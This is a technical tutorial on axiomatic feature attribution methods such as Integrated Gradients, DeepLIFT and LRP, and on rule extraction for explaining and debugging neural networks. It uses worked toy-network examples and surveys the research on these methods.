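# Axiomatic feature attribution and rule extraction for explaining and debugging deep networks

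## What attribution and rule extraction are

Feature attribution and rule extraction are two families of methods for explaining what a trained neural network does. An attribution method takes one prediction and divides the credit for it among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a question or the atoms of a molecule. Rule extraction turns the network's behaviour into readable statements of the form "if the input has this property, then the output is that". Rule extraction is older. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, review 89 papers and date the first method to 1988. The axiomatic approach to attribution in deep networks came later, when Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients and defended it by properties they thought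 attribution methods should have.

Anyone with a copy of a network can print every number in it. But one prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar points out in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, and no person can follow them all from input to output.

### A network as a function

For attribution, a network is a function F that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, for one possible answer. Layers of simple units compute this score. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A very common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*,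 write the whole operation as ReLU(Σ wⱼaⱼ + b), where the a's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights and b the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network makes few errors on examples that people have labeled with the right answers.

Take a question classifier, a network that reads a question and predicts what kind of answer it calls for: a number, a date, a yes or no. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a real one for their 2017 paper. A toy version can have three inputs, each equal to 1 if a certain word is in the question and 0 if it is not: x₁ for "how", x₂ for "many", x₃ for "townships". (A real network represents each word by a long list of numbers, but nothing here depends on that.) Let its score for the answer type "number" be

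F(x) = 0.9 × ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0x₃ − 4)

For the question "how many townships", the sum in brackets is 2 + 3 + 0 − 4 = 1, so the score is 0.9. Without "many", the sum falls to −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the score is 0. Removing "how" instead also gives a score of 0, so the unit responds only when both words are present.

The gradient gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. At "how many townships", lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.99 lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.873, a rate of 2.7. The rate for x₁ is 1.8 and for x₃ it is 0. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a feature is its coefficient, and practitioners have long read coefficients as a measure of importance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan observed in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), the forerunner of the 2017 paper, that this makes the gradient the natural thing to try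 on a deep network.

But a gradient describes only how the score changes very close to one input, so a feature can matter a great deal even when its gradient is zero. For "how townships", the unit is off, and raising x₂ from 0 to 0.01 leaves the score at 0, so the gradient is zero. Raising x₂ to 1 brings the score to 0.9.

### Credit needs a comparison

An attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), one per feature, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x) relative to a baseline input x′. The contribution is positive if xᵢ raises the prediction and negative if it lowers it. With images, people usually view the list as a heat map, where colour or brightness marks the pixels with the largest contributions.

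The baseline stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or a question with no words. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by appealing to how people assign blame. Someone who blames a flood on a blocked drain is comparing what happened with what would have happened had the drain been clear. Philosophers have built theories of causation on the same intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the basic idea is that a causal claim means roughly "if the first event had not occurred, the second would not have occurred", and decades of argument have cast doubt on every simple version.

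Even the toy network has a difficulty of this kind. Deleting either "how" or "many" lowers the score by 0.9. If each word is credited with the drop its deletion causes, the two together get 1.8, twice the score to be divided, so splitting the 0.9 requires another principle. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the straight line from baseline to input, gives 0.36 to "how" and 0.54 to "many". The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added, gives the two words 0.45 each. Both splits add up to 0.9 and give "townships" nothing.

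The split also depends on the baseline. All of these figures compare "how many townships" with an empty question. If the baseline is "how townships" instead, "many" gets the whole 0.9, because it is the only word that differs. Both answers are valid. The first explains why the question scored 0.9 when an empty one would have scored 0, and the second explains why it scored higher than "how townships". *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) treats attributions this way, as contrastive explanations relative to chosen reference inputs, and connects the idea to psychological research on how people explain things. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reduces the choice of baseline to the question "Compared to what?"

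*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, argues that a baseline is also useful because it captures a feature's full effect, while a gradient captures only small local variations.

An attribution is not a causal claim about the world outside the network. For example, a lending model's refusal may be attributed largely to the applicant's postcode. But moving house might change the applicant's rent and income as well as the postcode, so the attribution does not show how moving would affect the score. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attribution with real-world causation is a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

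### Rules and fidelity

A rule pairs a readable condition on the input with the output that the condition implies. Suppose the toy network answers "number" whenever its score is above 0.5. Then its treatment of "how many townships" can appear in either form:

- Attribution (Integrated Gradients, empty question as baseline): how 0.36, many 0.54, townships 0.
- Rule: IF the question contains "how" AND "many", THEN the answer is a number.

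The attribution applies only to this question. It gives the magnitude of each word's contribution but doesn't show that neither word would have been enough alone. The rule shows this and also covers new questions, but it omits the magnitudes.

Craven and Shavlik's definition of the extraction task, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, is still useful. The task is to take a trained network and its training data and produce a description that people can understand and that classifies inputs the way the network does. They measured success by fidelity, the share of test examples on which the description and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the share on which the description gives the right answer.

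Three words give eight possible questions, and the rule above agrees with the toy network on all eight, so its fidelity is 100%. A shorter rule, "IF the question contains 'many', THEN the answer is a number", fails on the two questions that have "many" without "how", so its fidelity is 75%. It would probably do better on questions people really ask, since "many" often follows "how", so a fidelity figure means little without knowing which inputs were used to measure it. High fidelity also doesn't make a rule correct. The toy network gives "the total number of points scored" a score of 0, and the rule agrees, but both are wrong. This agreement is useful for finding faults, because a rule that corrected the network's mistakes would hide them.

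The attribution methods discussed here explain single predictions. *Methods Overview* calls such methods local, as opposed to global methods, which describe a model's average behaviour. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list both local and global rules, and a local rule may explain only the decision on one input. Going from local to global always requires an inference. Attributions for a hundred questions explain only those hundred predictions, so a rule that someone derives from them is a hypothesis about all other questions and needs its own test.

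### What debugging means here

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines a bug as any contamination of learning or prediction that leads a model to predict incorrectly or to learn associations that cause errors. The contamination may be in the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs it later receives. Bugs in ordinary software usually show up as wrong outputs, but under this wider definition a network can have a serious bug even if every answer checked so far is correct.

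The typical case is a model that is right for the wrong reason. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects examples. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs, and another recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, as did the rate of pneumonia. Ordinary testing tends to miss such faults because the test images often come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same tags, snow and markers. A model can therefore score well in testing and then do worse at a new hospital.

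The tag and the snow are spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but aren't valid reasons for it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines an attribute and a label as spuriously correlated if the label is more or less common among examples with the attribute than it is overall. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it would also include the valid link between "how many" and numeric answers. Statistics can detect an association, but judging whether it is a valid reason for the label requires knowledge of the task.

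A network doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its training data. MNLI, for example, is a large collection of sentence pairs that people have labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Attribution and rule extraction are supposed to help determine whether a particular network trained on MNLI uses "never" in its predictions.

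Sundararajan and colleagues tried Integrated Gradients on five networks: one that recognises objects in photographs, one that grades diabetic eye disease from images of the retina, the question classifier, a translation system, and a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. The attributions revealed flaws in two of them. In the question classifier, the name "charles" was getting credit for a yes/no prediction, which is an unwanted correlation. The chemistry network had a design flaw that made it treat atoms alike even when they had different neighbours.

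### Why the 2017 paper turned to axioms

All of this assumes that the attribution is correct, which is hard to check. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues described a photograph that an image classifier had labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. They drew a heat map from the gradients, and most of the bright pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Either the network was using the background, or gradients were a poor measure of importance. To find out which, they blacked out those regions and ran the network again. The label stayed the same and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so they concluded that the gradients were a poor measure.

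Even a test this clean is inconclusive, because a score can also survive the loss of a region when the network has a second cue that is enough by itself. A falling score is harder to interpret. The same paper compared Integrated Gradients with plain gradients on 150 images by blacking out the 5,000 pixels that each method ranked highest, about a tenth of each image. Removing the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered the score more. But as the researchers warned, a photograph with thousands of black dots is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

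They also compared the heat maps with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. On 82 of 100 images, Integrated Gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the box than gradients did. But a network may also use the surroundings, as the object classifier apparently did with the leaf under a cabbage butterfly. If it does, a correct attribution should fall partly outside the box, which lowers its score on this test.

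By 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had concluded that no empirical test they could think of would show whether a poor result came from the altered test images, a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. This is a particular problem for debugging, which aims to find out whether the model is faulty, so one cannot assume that the model works correctly in order to evaluate the method.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by stating axioms, which are requirements that any acceptable method must meet, and then proving that a given method meets them. One axiom, for instance, requires a method to give some credit to a feature if changing that feature alone changes the prediction. The proof holds for every network that meets its mathematical conditions, and nobody has to judge whether a heat map looks sensible.

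A proof excludes only the faults that the axioms forbid, so Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that this approach rules out artifacts of the attribution method is too strong. In the toy network, shares of 0.36 and 0.54 add up to the score, but so do 0.45 and 0.45. Choosing between them takes a further axiom, which also has to be justified. Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that when two methods disagree, asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

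## The axioms, and the methods that break them

Sundararajan and colleagues called two of their axioms, Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance, fundamental. Plain gradients violate Sensitivity(a), and several methods designed to repair gradients violate implementation invariance. Four further axioms narrow the remaining methods. Most of the examples below use the toy question classifier, F(x) = 0.9 × ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4), where x₁ stands for "how" and x₂ for "many". Its third input, "townships", has no effect.

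| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets non-zero credit. | Adding "many" to "how townships" raises the score from 0 to 0.9, so "many" must get credit. |
| Sensitivity(b) | A feature on which the function does not depend gets zero credit. | "Townships" gets 0. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. | 1.8 × ReLU(x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 2) is the same function as F, so its attributions must be the same. |
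| Completeness | The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). | 0.36 + 0.54 + 0 = 0.9. |
| Linearity | The attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. | If two networks give "many" 0.5 and 0.3, the average of the networks gives it 0.4. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal credit. | In ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), "how" and "many" get 0.5 each. |

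The two sensitivity axioms are hard to dispute. They require a nonzero attribution for a feature that changed the prediction on its own and a zero attribution for one that can never change it. Completeness matters most when people use the model's score as a quantity. If a model sets an insurance premium, for example, the attributions should account for the whole premium. Linearity preserves any additive structure of the model in the explanation, and symmetry preservation requires equal attributions for features that play the same role.

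Sundararajan and colleagues gave two reasons for implementation invariance. First, attribution means dividing credit for an output among the inputs, and that definition doesn't involve hidden layers. Second, a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so two training runs can produce different weights that compute the same function. Any difference between the explanations for the two runs would then be an accident of training.

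Two networks compute the same function only if their outputs are equal at every possible input, including inputs that nobody would supply. The network 0.9 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the same scores as the toy classifier on all eight questions that three words can form, but the two differ at fractional values such as x₁ = x₂ = 0.6. They are therefore different functions, and the axiom allows their attributions to differ.

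### Why completeness implies Sensitivity(a)

Suppose the input x and the baseline x′ differ only in feature i, and their predictions differ. By completeness, a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′), which is not zero. If every unchanged feature gets zero credit, the sum is just aᵢ, so aᵢ is not zero, as Sensitivity(a) requires.

Sundararajan and colleagues left the "if" in that argument unstated, but the proof needs it. A method that always gave the whole difference to x₁ would be complete but would violate Sensitivity(a) whenever only x₂ had changed. Sarpong and Commey list the missing premise as a separate axiom called missingness. Methods that multiply by xᵢ − xᵢ′ satisfy it automatically. Sensitivity(a) doesn't imply completeness, because doubling every credit that a complete method assigns leaves Sensitivity(a) intact and breaks completeness.

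Sensitivity(a) is also narrow, since it constrains only pairs of input and baseline that differ in one feature. A photograph and a black image differ in almost every pixel, and for such a pair, completeness guarantees only that some pixel gets credit.

### Gradients

A feature's gradient measures how quickly the output changes with that feature, not how much the feature contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, whose total value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second has the larger gradient, but if someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. The gradient × input method calculates these contributions by multiplying each gradient by the feature's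 value.

It works for linear models and fails when the output goes flat. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2:

- At the baseline, f(0) = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0.
- At the input, f(2) = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1.
- The output climbs until x reaches 1 and is constant after that, so the gradient at 2 is 0 and the credit is 2 × 0 = 0.

The output rose by 1 and x is the only feature, yet x gets no credit, which violates Sensitivity(a) and completeness. Credits can also be too large. For "how many townships", gradient × input gives the two active words credits of 1.8 and 2.7, a total of 4.5 for a score of 0.9. The method still satisfies the other four axioms, according to the comparison in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021).

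Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out a related fault, which is that gradient × input can jump at a threshold. For a single unit ReLU(x − 10), it gives x no credit just below x = 10 and a credit of about 10 just above it, although the output is still close to zero.

Saturation is a bigger problem in some networks than in others, and a user can't tell how big from the heat map. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues scaled 30 photographs from black up to full brightness and recorded the activations inside an image classifier. In the deepest layer they examined, the pattern across 50,176 units hardly changed once brightness passed about 60%. They also tested a language model that gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient-based credit for "more" was only −0.0009,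 and it had the wrong sign. On handwritten digits, though, Shrikumar and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients did no better than gradient × input at choosing which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. They took this as a sign that saturation is uncommon there.

### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Computing a gradient means sending a signal backward from the output, multiplying by weights along the way. At each ReLU the signal either continues or stops. Two methods for visualising image classifiers, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, change the condition for stopping:

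- For the ordinary gradient, the signal stops if the ReLU's input was negative when the network made its prediction.
- For DeconvNet, it stops if the backward signal is itself negative, whatever the ReLU's input was.
- For guided backpropagation, it stops in either case.

In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the minus sign in front of the ReLU makes the backward signal reaching it −1. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both block negative signals at a ReLU, so x gets zero credit, as it did from the gradient. This happens at every x, even at 0.5, where the gradient is 1 and gives the right answer.

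The main text of the 2017 paper explains both failures by saying that the signal passes only through ReLUs that are on at the input. Guided backpropagation has this condition and one other, but DeconvNet doesn't have it. The paper's appendix gives an explanation that covers both methods, using the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). With x₁ fixed at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is negative, and both methods block negative signals there, so x₂ gets no credit for a change it caused alone.

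The methods thus tend to lose evidence against a prediction, which someone debugging a model may need. Shrikumar and colleagues saw a practical effect of this in a simulation where a network had to detect the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, in artificial DNA sequences. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input gave positive credit to TAL1 patterns on the task of detecting GATA1.

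### Passing scores back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the input. In the basic rule, unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ back in proportion to what each input contributed to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

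Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero. If each layer passes on everything it receives, the shares at the input add up to the output score. They may not if the rule lets biases absorb part of the relevance.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, works with differences from a baseline. It first runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records every activation. For a linear step, the contribution of an input is its weight times its change. For a ReLU or another one-input function, the Rescale rule uses a multiplier,

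m = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input).

The method computes a feature's credit by multiplying the weights and multipliers along each route from the feature to the output, adding up these products, and multiplying the sum by the feature's change. In the toy classifier, the sum inside the ReLU moves from −4 for the empty question to 1 for "how many townships", and the score moves from 0 to 0.9. The combined multiplier is 0.9/5 = 0.18, so "how" gets 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 and "many" gets 3 × 0.18 = 0.54. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore ½, whereas the gradient was 0, and x gets 2 × (−1) × ½ × (−1) = 1, the full change in the output.

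Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule are all the same backward pass with a different slope at each nonlinear unit. For a unit with activation function φ, input z and baseline input z̄, the slopes are:

- gradient × input: φ′(z)
- ε-LRP: φ(z)/z
- DeepLIFT: (φ(z) − φ(z̄))/(z − z̄)

For a ReLU, φ(z)/z is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which matches the gradient. So on ReLU networks ε-LRP is the same as gradient × input, and it gives x no credit in the saturation example. This contradicts the 2017 paper's claim that both LRP and DeepLIFT solve the sensitivity problem. With other activation functions the ratio can become very large. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at zero, the ratio is about 50 when z = 0.01, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed on networks built from sigmoids.

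The Rescale rule can also miss an input's contribution. For a network that computes the smaller of two inputs, it gives all the credit to the smaller one. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which measures the effects of positive and negative changes separately. It measures each effect with and without the other change, then averages the two results. With a baseline of zero, it gives each input half the credit. RevealCancel beat the other backpropagation methods on the digit-erasing task, but on the DNA task, applying it throughout the network added noise, and a mixture of the two rules worked better.

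### Two networks, one function

The 2017 appendix shows what DeepLIFT gives up in return. It uses these two networks:

- A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B compute the same function and differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the outputs are equal. If x₁ is below 1, both networks output 0. In A, ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative, and subtracting ReLU(x₂) cannot make it positive. In B, ReLU(x₁ − 1) is 0, so the outer ReLU receives zero or less.

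At the input (3, 1) both networks output 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both output 0. The Rescale rule then gives:

| Step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier at the first ReLU on x₁ | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 (input from −1 to 2, output from 0 to 2) |
| Multiplier at the ReLU on x₂ | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Multiplier at the outer ReLU | 1/2 (input from −1 to 1, output from 0 to 1) | 1/1 = 1 (input from 0 to 1, output from 0 to 1) |
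| Credit for x₁ | 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
| Credit for x₂ | −1 × 1 × ½ = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

Both pairs add up to 1, so completeness holds in each network, but implementation invariance fails. Sarpong and Commey's table of gradient and backpropagation methods incorrectly marks the Rescale rule as implementation invariant, as this example shows.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule, by which the gradient through several steps is the product of the gradients of the steps. The rule is exact for gradients, so they don't depend on how a network splits a function into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues are right that the rule fails for finite differences, but their formula doesn't show this. It has a single chain of quantities, so the intermediate differences cancel and the rule still holds. The rule starts to fail when several signals meet at a nonlinear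 unit.

In network B, as the input moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the first ReLU on x₁ is off for the first third of the path. x₂ is already growing, so the input to the outer ReLU falls to −⅓ before rising to 1, and the outer ReLU is on only for the second half. DeepLIFT uses only the endpoint values of that input, 0 and 1, so it misses the dip and gives the outer ReLU a multiplier of 1. It multiplies this by the first ReLU's ⅔ to get ⅔ for x₁. The true average slope is ½, the share of the path on which both ReLUs are on. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along the whole line and attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks.

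On this pair of networks, LRP breaks either invariance or completeness, depending on how it treats the biases. If it gives them their share of the relevance, x₁ and x₂ get credits of 3 and −1 in both networks, but these add up to 2 when the output is 1. If it gives the biases no share, the credits add up to 1, but they differ between the networks. They are 1.5 and −0.5 for A and 2 and −1 for B, as with DeepLIFT.

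Other LRP rules can fail much more severely. The z⁺ rule, for example, sends relevance only through positive contributions. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests it on an image network in which some regions of the image have no connection to the output being explained. The researchers inserted a layer with two extra units that each summed the activations from the disconnected regions. One fed into the output with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign, so their effects cancelled and the function stayed the same. The z⁺ rule sent no relevance through the negative unit, and almost all the relevance went to regions that could not affect the output.

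### The case for layer-wise methods

Defenders of these methods can reply that the implementation is part of what they want to explain. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) grants that implementation invariance is desirable for anyone who views the network as a function, but describes rule-based methods as following messages between units, so they depend on the network's structure by design. This dependence has a practical benefit, because a layer-wise pass also produces a score for every intermediate unit without extra computation, as *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out. Some researchers have used such scores to find and remove a model's reliance on spurious cues.

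That is a good argument for scoring hidden units, which exist only in a particular implementation. It is weaker for scores on the input. Someone who sees that x₁ got 2 in one network and 1.5 in another can't tell from this where the 1 was subtracted, and may well conclude that the networks behave differently. A method that uses the network's structure may also ignore part of it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that most of the modified backpropagation methods they analysed, though not DeepLIFT, gave explanations that were independent of the parameters of later layers.

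A partial remedy is to rewrite every network in a standard form before explaining it, for example by merging consecutive linear steps into one. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* calls this canonization. It would undo the trick with the two cancelling units, because the inserted layer is linear and sits directly before another linear layer, but it would not make A and B alike, since neither has two linear steps in a row.

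The other defence of these methods is that they need less computation. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, as *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) emphasises, while Sundararajan and colleagues typically used 20 to 300 gradient computations for Integrated Gradients. The difference hardly matters for a single image, but it matters a great deal when developers compute attributions at every training step to steer a model away from unwanted features. Hesse and colleagues cite one case in which doing so with Integrated Gradients made training take thirty times as long. In tests by Ancona and colleagues, DeepLIFT's attributions correlated very highly with those of Integrated Gradients, especially on simple models, so DeepLIFT is often a reasonable substitute.

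Hesse and colleagues made attribution fast without giving up the axioms by restricting the network. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The gradient is then constant along the line from a zero baseline to the input, so gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients exactly. They removed the biases from existing designs and reported surprisingly little loss of accuracy.

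### Transformers and the backward game

DeepLIFT stops agreeing with Integrated Gradients when a network multiplies signals together. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) rises from 0 at the zero baseline to 2 at (3, 1). DeepLIFT's modified backward pass credits each input with 2, for a total of 4, so even completeness fails.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, multiply signals throughout. In their attention layers, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, and the network computes those weights from the same input. They also normalise each position's activations by a mean and variance that depend on the input. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes how recent methods handle these operations. Conservative propagation (2022) and DAVE (2026) treat the attention weights and normalisation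 statistics as fixed numbers and pass relevance only through the information being averaged. AttnLRP (2024) also passes relevance through the computation of the attention weights. Holding the weights fixed restores a simple backward pass, but the result explains the prediction only given those weights, not why the network computed them.

The same 2026 paper offers a common theory of these backward rules by treating attribution as a two-player game. Play starts at the output and moves back through the network. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues to a unit in the previous layer, and the turn changes whenever the route crosses a negative weight. The players' best strategies produce a distribution over routes. A feature's attribution is the total weight of the routes that reach it on one player's turn, minus the total weight of the routes that reach it on the opponent's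 turn.

Two theorems show that the two versions of the game yield existing methods on ReLU networks. The Stopping Game yields the gradient. In the Routing Game, players choose routes at random but favour those with larger contributions, and a temperature sets how strongly they do so. At temperature 1, the Routing Game yields the αβ family of LRP rules, which scale positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. The z⁺ rule is the case α = 1, β = 0.

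Changing the game produces new rules. On a vision transformer, the rule from a game with a lower temperature and an aversion to noisy attention scored 0.711 for the share of attribution that fell on the labelled object, against 0.644 for the best existing method. The researchers had tuned it for that measure, and it did worse on a test of whether removing the top-ranked pixels lowers the network's score, where AttnLRP was best. They also state that a network's architecture does not determine which game to play. The user therefore still has to choose a rule by choosing a game, and the family of games produces both the gradient, which is implementation invariant, and the z⁺ rule, which is not.

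## How Integrated Gradients is computed

Integrated Gradients works with ordinary gradients, so it keeps their implementation invariance. It gets around saturation by averaging the gradient over the whole straight line from baseline to input, whereas gradient × input uses only the end of that line. The credit for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + a(x − x′)) da

The variable a measures how far along the line a point lies, from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, the points in between are darker copies of the photograph. The gradient for feature i at each point is ∂F/∂xᵢ. Since a covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average gradient along the line. Multiplying it by xᵢ − xᵢ′, the feature's change from baseline to input, converts this rate into an amount of output. Economists had already used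 the same formula, under the name Aumann–Shapley, to divide costs.

For the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the points on the line are x = 2a, where a runs from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2a is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, so Integrated Gradients attributes 2 × ½ = 1 to x, which is the full change in the output. Gradient × input attributes 0 to x because the gradient at the input is 0.

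### Why the credits add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(a) = F(x′ + a(x − x′)) be the network's output at the point a. As a grows, each feature moves at its own constant speed xᵢ − xᵢ′, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

g′(a) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + a(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and the right side into the sum of all the IGᵢ. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the same proof in one line by citing the line-integral version of the theorem.

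A ReLU network has no derivative at points where a unit switches on or off, but this is usually harmless. The line normally crosses only finitely many such points, and the output doesn't jump there, so one can apply the theorem to each stretch between them and add up the results. The proof fails if the output does jump. For example, a function that is 0 up to x = 0.5 and 1 beyond it has a gradient of 0 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives x an attribution of 0 even when the output rises by 1. Integrated Gradients should therefore be applied to a classifier's score rather than its final label, which changes abruptly at a threshold.

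### The algorithm

For most networks nobody can write the integral down in closed form, so software averages the gradients at m points instead. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this procedure:

1. Choose the output score to explain, such as the probability of one class, and a baseline.
2. Interpolate. Place m points on the line, at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m.
3. Run the network forward and backward at each point to get the gradient of the score.
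4. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − xᵢ′.
6. Add up the credits and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m and repeat.

One backward pass computes the gradients for all features, so the number of passes depends on m, not on the number of pixels. The gradient at each point can be computed independently, so a graphics processor can process many points at once.

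Integrated Gradients can be computed by hand for F = ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) at the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0). For non-negative inputs, F is the same function as networks A and B, for which DeepLIFT gave different attributions. The points on the line from the baseline to the input are (3a, a), where a runs from 0 to 1, so the sum inside the ReLU is 3a − 1 − a = 2a − 1. This sum is negative on the first half of the line, where both gradients are 0, and positive on the second half, where the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The average gradients are therefore ½ and −½, and the credits are 3 × ½ = 1.5 for x₁ and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for x₂. They add up to 1, the output at (3, 1).

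With m = 5, the algorithm samples a = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The unit is on at three of these points, so the average gradients are 0.6 and −0.6, the credits are 1.8 and −0.6, and the total is 1.2 instead of 1. With 101 steps, the unit is on at 51 points and the total is about 1.01. Four steps happen to give exactly 1, because software treats the gradient at the switching point, a = 0.5, as zero, which leaves two of the four points in the active half.

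### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues usually used 20 to 300 steps, and found that this brought the total attribution within 5% of the correct value. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation system because that network is highly nonlinear.

For smooth functions, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) bounds the error of the endpoint rule used above. On a straight segment, the error in the total attribution is at most L‖x − x′‖²/(2m), where L limits how fast the gradient can change along the segment. Doubling the number of steps, m, halves the bound. But L is generally unknown, and for a ReLU network it doesn't exist because the gradient jumps.

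Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the gap on about 40,000 photographs with the image classifier InceptionV3. They also tried placing the points better. On 200 images they estimated where along the line the gradients change fastest, which for a black baseline was at around 10% of full brightness, and they then concentrated the points there for every other image. The gaps, as a share of F(x) − F(x′), were:

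| Steps | Evenly spaced points | Points placed by Swain and Singhi |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71% | 40% |
| 32 | 37% | 22% |
| 64 | 17% | 12% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

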